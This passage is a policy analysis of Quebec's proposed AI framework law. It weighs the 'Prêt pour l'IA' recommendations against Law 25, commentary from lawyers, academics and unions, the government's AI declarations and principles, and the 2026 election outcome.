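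If a recruiter confirms the software's rejection and has taken a real part in the decision, the applicant loses the specific protections of section 12.1. She can still ask for the personal information the employer holds about her, which should include any score linked to her name, but the section no longer entitles her to the reasons for the decision. An employer could avoid the duty to explain by adding a recruiter who nearly always agrees with the software. The section does not define "exclusively", so the applicant could argue that a recruiter who approves a hundred rejections without reading them adds nothing to the decision. But she would first have to learn that the employer had used software, and a notice about profiling might be the only sign of it.

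A risk-based law would close this gap more reliably, because the software can do the same harm whether or not a recruiter approves its choice. The right to know under RC-2 would probably not help the applicant, since she may have dealt only with the recruiter. She would need the law either to class hiring as high-risk or to include the working group's broader duty to notify people whenever AI affects their rights.

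If an employer's chatbot answers a job applicant's questions without collecting personal information, Law 25 does not apply, and the employer owes her no notice or privacy impact assessment. The framework law that "Prêt pour l'IA" proposes would require the employer to tell her that she was not talking to a person. It would not protect her from a wrong answer about the application deadline, because the minimum standards proposed for limited-risk uses concern transparency, not accuracy.

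Law 25 doesn't apply to a chatbot that collects no personal information, but this case is less common than it might seem. If a job applicant gives an employer's chatbot her name and asks whether the office is accessible to someone with her disability, and the employer stores the conversation, it has collected personal information, some of it sensitive, and Law 25 applies.

### What the CAI wants changed

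In *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), its five-year report on the statutes it oversees, the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (CAI) proposes improvements that build on Law 25. It says AI has entered every part of people's lives and argues that digital technology has exposed limits in the foundations of privacy law, in Quebec and elsewhere. It therefore calls for a collective reflection on the future of privacy regulation.

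This supports the Conseil's view that Law 25 is not enough, though it is not an endorsement of the framework law. Reforming privacy law could strengthen people's control over their information and still leave out systems that use no personal information. The two reforms would overlap most in cases like the recruiter's. Quebec could address those cases without waiting for a general AI law by extending section 12.1 to decisions that software strongly influences.

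More rights would mean more work for the regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information du Québec (CAI), and for the organisations that have to answer requests. In its 2024–2025 annual report, the CAI stresses that it needs the means to carry out its mission fully, and describes a review of its complaint procedures meant to focus its oversight on the most crucial issues. Public bodies are already struggling with an older duty, answering access-to-information requests on time. In 2024–2025, government ministries took more than 30 days, the longest period the law normally allows, to process 27% of these requests.

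## How lawyers judged the proposals and what Quebec did with them

Lawyers welcomed "Prêt pour l'IA" but wrote little about its details. BLG's *Ready for AI*, which the Canadian law firm published in February 2024, mostly summarizes the 12 main recommendations. Its author, Simon Du Perron, gives his opinion only in the last paragraph, where he calls the Conseil's rigour in outlining a legal framework "especially praiseworthy". He then warns that a Quebec bill would create "interoperability challenges" with draft laws elsewhere, and advises companies to monitor them all closely.

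A company that sells the same hiring software in Montreal, Toronto and Paris would face this problem if each place defined a risky system differently and required its own assessment. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy proposed aligning the Quebec law with federal and international rules. The end of AIDA later weakened both the objection and their proposed solution.

Du Perron did not assess the two choices most open to legal dispute: letting an unelected body draft regulations, and placing a new regulator alongside the CAI. The final report is vague on both, so a lawyer's opinion would have been useful.

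The Quebec law firm Langlois published *Legal framework for artificial intelligence* (2023) three months before the report, so it couldn't assess the proposals, but it addressed the same question. Like the Conseil, Langlois pointed out that existing law already applied to AI. It still wrote that "all agree" an AI-specific law would improve transparency, fairness and security. Later testimony to Parliament showed that this overstated the consensus. The firm's prediction that Canada and Quebec were a long way from anything concrete was more accurate.

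*Le Québec se positionne à l'égard de l'IA* (2024) also recommends a Quebec AI law, to give businesses legal certainty. It was published by Obvia, a research observatory at Université Laval that studies the social effects of AI. Obvia describes itself as a key participant in the Conseil's consultation and takes its main argument for the law from the Conseil's own thematic file, so its endorsement is not independent. It also suggests that researchers could help small AI firms, which often lack the means to meet new legal duties, assess the effects of their products. The firms could then use that work as a selling point.

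### A warning against repeating Ottawa's mistakes

Lahcen Fatah, a doctoral student who teaches engineering ethics at Polytechnique Montréal, critiqued the report more fully in *Policy Options*, the magazine of the Institute for Research on Public Policy (IRPP) in Montreal. He welcomed a provincial law but wanted Quebec to avoid the faults of the federal one.

The first fault was poor consultation. Ottawa had not consulted the public on the original version of AIDA, and critics had attacked its later consultation on a code of conduct for generative AI as opaque. Fatah thought the Conseil's public forum of 2 November 2023 was little better. He said the panel lacked diversity and the organisers had chosen it on unclear criteria. He described a series of speeches with a few brief questions from the audience and no space for citizens, researchers and business people to talk to one another.

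The Conseil could cite its workshops and the 422 contributions to its questionnaire, which Fatah does not weigh against the forum. But the dates support him on the legal proposals, because the working group on governance finished its report at the end of October, a few days before the forum. A better debate there could have influenced only the final report. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy propose public consultation on every future draft regulation and a permanent discussion forum. Whether these would satisfy Fatah depends on who chooses the participants and the agenda, which the report does not specify.

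Fatah also warned against the fear that strict rules would hold back innovation, which he had heard repeatedly in the discussions before the report. He argued that regulating the web giants earlier might have prevented problems such as news blocking on some platforms. The Conseil largely agreed, since its case for a law also rests on the harms of a laissez-faire approach to digital technology.

His remedies go further than the report in three places:

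- **Bans.** Fatah wants Quebec to prohibit systems that may infringe rights and freedoms, including biometric recognition and social scoring by or for public authorities. The report would also ban scoring citizens on their behaviour, but it would allow biometric identification in regulated sectors under binding rules.
- **Data.** He wants people to be able to examine the data behind an algorithm where necessary. The report's independent evaluations would cover only the state's own systems.
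- **Deepfakes.** He wants specific penalties for creating or spreading malicious deepfakes. The report proposes only that producers disclose the origin of AI-generated content.

The proposal on deepfakes is the most persuasive, because a penalty can reach the dishonest producers whom a labelling rule would miss. Fatah's proposed ban is too broad as worded. Almost any system that ranks people may discriminate, so a ban on everything that "may" infringe a right would leave little for the report's high-risk level to regulate. His examples are Amazon's recruitment software, which penalised qualified women, and COMPAS, which American courts used to predict reoffending and which was biased against Black defendants. These cases show why developers and users should test such systems for bias, but not that the law should forbid all software for hiring or for assessing risk.

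Fatah agreed with the Conseil that the law should cover government institutions.

### Whether existing law should come first

Antoine Guilmain, a lawyer at Gowling WLG and an associate professor at the Université de Sherbrooke, argued against rushing AI legislation when he testified before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 26 November 2025 (*Evidence*, 2025). He spoke for himself and about AI law generally, so his testimony applies to the Quebec proposal only by extension. But he practises in Quebec and used Law 25 as an example.

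Guilmain argued that legislators should look for gaps in existing law before imposing new requirements. Copyright, civil liability and data protection law already apply to AI, and jurists in the civil law tradition have long adapted old rules to new technologies case by case. The Conseil had partly done this review but concluded that Quebec needed a general statute, whereas Guilmain's method would start with narrower amendments. The working group's idea of easing the burden of proof would fit that method well, as would extending section 12.1 of the private-sector act to decisions that software only influences. Quebec could make both changes without a new authority.

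He also thought legislators should take their time. Quebec had taken five years to respond to the European Union's 2016 data protection regulation with Law 25. The EU's AI Act had been in force only since August 2024, and a week before the hearing European officials had already proposed longer deadlines and lighter duties for smaller firms. RP-1, by contrast, asked Quebec to start without delay. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy would reply that waiting has drawbacks too, and that a law that sets out principles, backed by flexible regulations, is easier to correct than a detailed one.

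That reply is open to another of Guilmain's complaints about AIDA. He counted at least 70 references to future regulations in its latest version, which was about 20 pages long. Like AIDA, the Quebec proposal sets no deadline for its regulations.

Guilmain's last point was that heavier obligations do not necessarily protect the public better. He called Law 25 "extremely onerous" and told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that it puts small and medium-sized businesses in untenable situations. He objected in particular to the way Quebec adds impact assessments to almost every law, which he considered unfeasible for most organisations, and he had more faith in training staff. He gave no figures, and a lawyer who advises organisations on compliance sees their costs more often than the benefits to the people whose data they hold. But the Conseil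 had also noted that small firms were having trouble. Besides scaled penalties and help with compliance, it could have proposed merging any new AI assessment with the privacy assessment that Law 25 already requires, which would have addressed Guilmain's objection more directly.

He did not oppose all AI legislation. He wanted any future law to be based on risk, to take account of AI's current limitations, to assign responsibility along the chain from developer to user, and to match international concepts. In principle, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy's proposal is based on risk and matches international concepts. It also identifies the problem of shared responsibility but does not solve it.

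### The unions' demand for a place

The CSN, one of Quebec's main union federations, responded on the day the Conseil published the report. It broadly welcomed the recommendations and called for a framework law as soon as possible, provided that civil society, and unions first of all, help draft it and decide how it applies in workplaces. Its president, Caroline Senneville, argued that workers are most affected by AI and that how the law is applied would matter most.

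The report offers unions a chance to be heard but does not guarantee them a seat on the transitional committee. That committee, proposed in RP-12, would include representatives of civil society, and the proposed authority would consult stakeholders on its draft regulations. The government could meet both requirements without giving unions much influence over, for example, rules on software that monitors employees. RP-3, on modernising labour law, would give unions another opportunity to contribute, and the CSN promised to take part.

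Senneville also asked for a right to a human decision, citing the European data protection regulation. This right would go further than section 12.1, which only lets people submit observations after an automated decision.

In spring 2023, the CSN's teaching affiliate called for a moratorium on AI development. By February 2024, the CSN was asking for legislation and for further talks with unions about AI in schools and colleges, where it feared plagiarism and damage to the relationship between teachers and students.

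### A duty to declare AI projects

The government acted first on its own systems. On 29 February 2024, just over three weeks after the report came out, Éric Caire, the minister of cybersecurity and digital technology, required public bodies to declare every project or initiative that would use AI. The government presented this as its response to the proposal for a public register. It also announced a centre of expertise in AI, analytics and automation within the ministry, as its response to the recommendations on employees' digital skills and strategic AI projects.

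By June 2026, 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 AI projects, including automation, image processing, prediction and decision support. L'Écho de Laval's *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire* (2026), a La Presse Canadienne story, attributes the figures to Jonathan Kelly, the ministry's assistant deputy minister for AI.

These declarations give the government an inventory. A public register would also let a citizen find out, for example, whether a department uses AI to assess benefit claims. The ministry did not promise to publish the declarations when it created the duty to file them, and it is unclear whether anyone outside government can consult them. On the available evidence, Quebec has carried out the administrative part of RC-21 but has not created a public register.

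Kelly also said that the government had dropped plans for a generative AI chatbot on its main website after a 2024 experiment produced too many errors. It gave priority instead to internal tools, such as an assistant that helps call-centre employees find answers faster. Dropping the chatbot was a sensible precaution, though the report's minimum standards for chatbots would not have required it. With the internal tools, however, a caller has no way of knowing that an employee's answer came from an AI system, and may blame the wrong cause if the employee repeats a mistake. The report's proposed right to know when AI plays a part in a public service would cover this case.

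### Principles for public bodies

The ministry next adopted a statement of ten principles for the responsible use of AI by public bodies. It did so under section 21 of Quebec's act on the management of public bodies' information resources, according to BLG's *Ten principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence* (2024). The principles are respect for individuals and the rule of law, inclusion and equity, reliability, security, effectiveness, sustainability, transparency, explainability, responsibility and competence. When a public body uses an outside supplier, it must make sure that the supplier follows them too.

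The statement has some legal weight because the February 2024 announcement required public bodies to carry out any AI recommendation or framework the ministry issued. Two of the principles are also broader than Law 25's rules on exclusively automated decisions. Under these principles, public bodies should disclose when they use AI systems and clearly explain decisions, predictions or actions that concern a person.

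However, a principle is harder to enforce than a right. BLG mentions no penalty for a body that ignores the statement and no procedure for citizens to complain. The examples of compliance are fairly undemanding. A body can demonstrate transparency by putting up a sign that AI generates the service, or competence by training its staff before deployment. The Gouvernement du Québec's example of respect for individuals is a privacy impact assessment, which the access act already required. As BLG summarises them, none of the ten principles requires the independent evaluations with published results that RC-22 proposed for systems with serious effects.

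In October 2024, the ministry added a guide to publicly available generative AI tools. It tells employees never to enter personal or confidential information into them, to check the tools' output against other sources and to use only tools their organisation has approved. The education ministry produced a similar guide for teachers, based on the ten principles.

BLG found the principles clear and liked their similarity to international standards, especially while AIDA was in trouble. That similarity is an advantage for a law firm whose clients work across borders. But the ministry that promoted AI in the public service also wrote the rules for it, and there was no independent AI authority to check them.

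### What happened to the law and the authority

Quebec had not adopted the framework law by December 2026. The authority proposed in RP-2 stalled too, because that law would have given it its powers. There is no evidence that the government created the transitional committee proposed in RP-12. Public bodies acquired new duties, while businesses and individuals remained under the general law and Law 25.

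Quebec could legislate on digital technology when the government made it a priority. In May 2025, the culture minister tabled a bill to make French-language cultural content easier to find on digital platforms, and it became law on 12 December. *La souveraineté culturelle du Québec à l'ère de l'IA* (Beaudoin, Duhaime and colleagues, 2026), the second report of the government's advisory committee on the subject, recounts the bill's history. In June 2026, the committee was still urging the government to adopt the regulations needed to apply the law. A similar delay could leave a framework law on AI with principles but few usable rules.

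Beaudoin and colleagues also asked for a Quebec strategy on culture and AI. They worried that companies train models on creative works, often without permission or payment, and that people increasingly reach culture through chatbots. They called on every party to commit to a summit on culture, digital technology and AI within a year of the 2026 general election. These proposals cover only the cultural sector and would not replace a general AI law.

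The committee reports that Canada gave up its digital services tax under American pressure and that digital policy has become a recurring source of friction between the two countries. A Quebec AI law that binds American developers of foundation models could meet the same resistance.

### The 2026 election

AI regulation became an election issue, if a small one. Hackfest's *Élection québécoise 2026*, a comparison of party platforms by a Quebec cybersecurity organisation, summarises the positions before the vote on 5 October:

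| Party | On AI | On privacy law |
|---|---|---|
| Parti Québécois | A regulatory framework for the public and private sectors | More resources for the CAI; reform of the access and privacy law |
| Quebec Liberal Party | A flexible framework for both sectors, based on transparency | No documented commitment |
| Québec solidaire | A framework based on transparency, privacy and copyright | General principles; personal data stored in Quebec |
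| Conservative Party of Quebec | Ethical governance of AI for the state only | Looser rules under Law 25 for small businesses |
| Coalition Avenir Québec | Faster use of AI in the state | No documented commitment |

The Coalition Avenir Québec, which was in government when it received the Conseil's report, was campaigning on using AI, not on regulating the private sector. Three of its rivals wanted a broader framework, though Québec solidaire's promise included copyright, which is a federal matter. Hackfest found that no party had committed to testing AI systems for bias. The Parti Québécois gave no cost for its promises.

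The Parti Québécois formed the new government. On 21 October, Premier Paul St-Pierre Plamondon appointed Anne Nguyen, a newly elected member, as minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, according to CIME's *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026). He had praised her expertise in AI during the campaign. Nguyen had previously directed the Conseil's work on AI, so she knows the 2024 proposals firsthand. Her appointment makes a revival of RP-1 more plausible but does not commit the government to it.

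Nguyen's position in the government also limits what she can do alone. The new government has dismantled the Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology and placed its more than 2,000 employees under Alain Therrien, president of the Treasury Board. 95.7 KYK's *Le Québec envoie-t-il un signal de vulnérabilité aux pirates du monde entier ?* (2026) reports that Nguyen answers to Therrien and that the reorganisation, though already in effect, still needs a change in the law. Gilles Bélanger, a former digital minister, criticised the reorganisation and predicted job cuts. The ten principles and the public bodies' duty to declare AI projects came from the dismantled ministry, so someone at the Treasury Board will have to take over supervising them.

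The Gouvernement du Québec's *Conseil des ministres* lists the justice minister, Marie-Claude Sarrazin, as responsible for access to information and the protection of personal information. Stéphane Paquet holds the economic development and innovation portfolio, and Sébastien D'Astous is in charge of reducing the state's regulatory burden. A framework law would affect all three portfolios. Nguyen would have to agree with Sarrazin on how a new authority would work with the CAI, and a law with new assessments and penalties could be hard to reconcile with D'Astous's mandate.

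### Ottawa's new strategy

The federal government returned to AI policy with its *Stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle du Canada* (2026), subtitled "AI for all". A strategy can direct federal spending and announce future laws, but it does not impose duties on companies as AIDA would have done. It therefore leaves Quebec free to legislate within its own powers but gives the province no federal statute to align with. A later federal act could change that and would prevail over conflicting Quebec rules.
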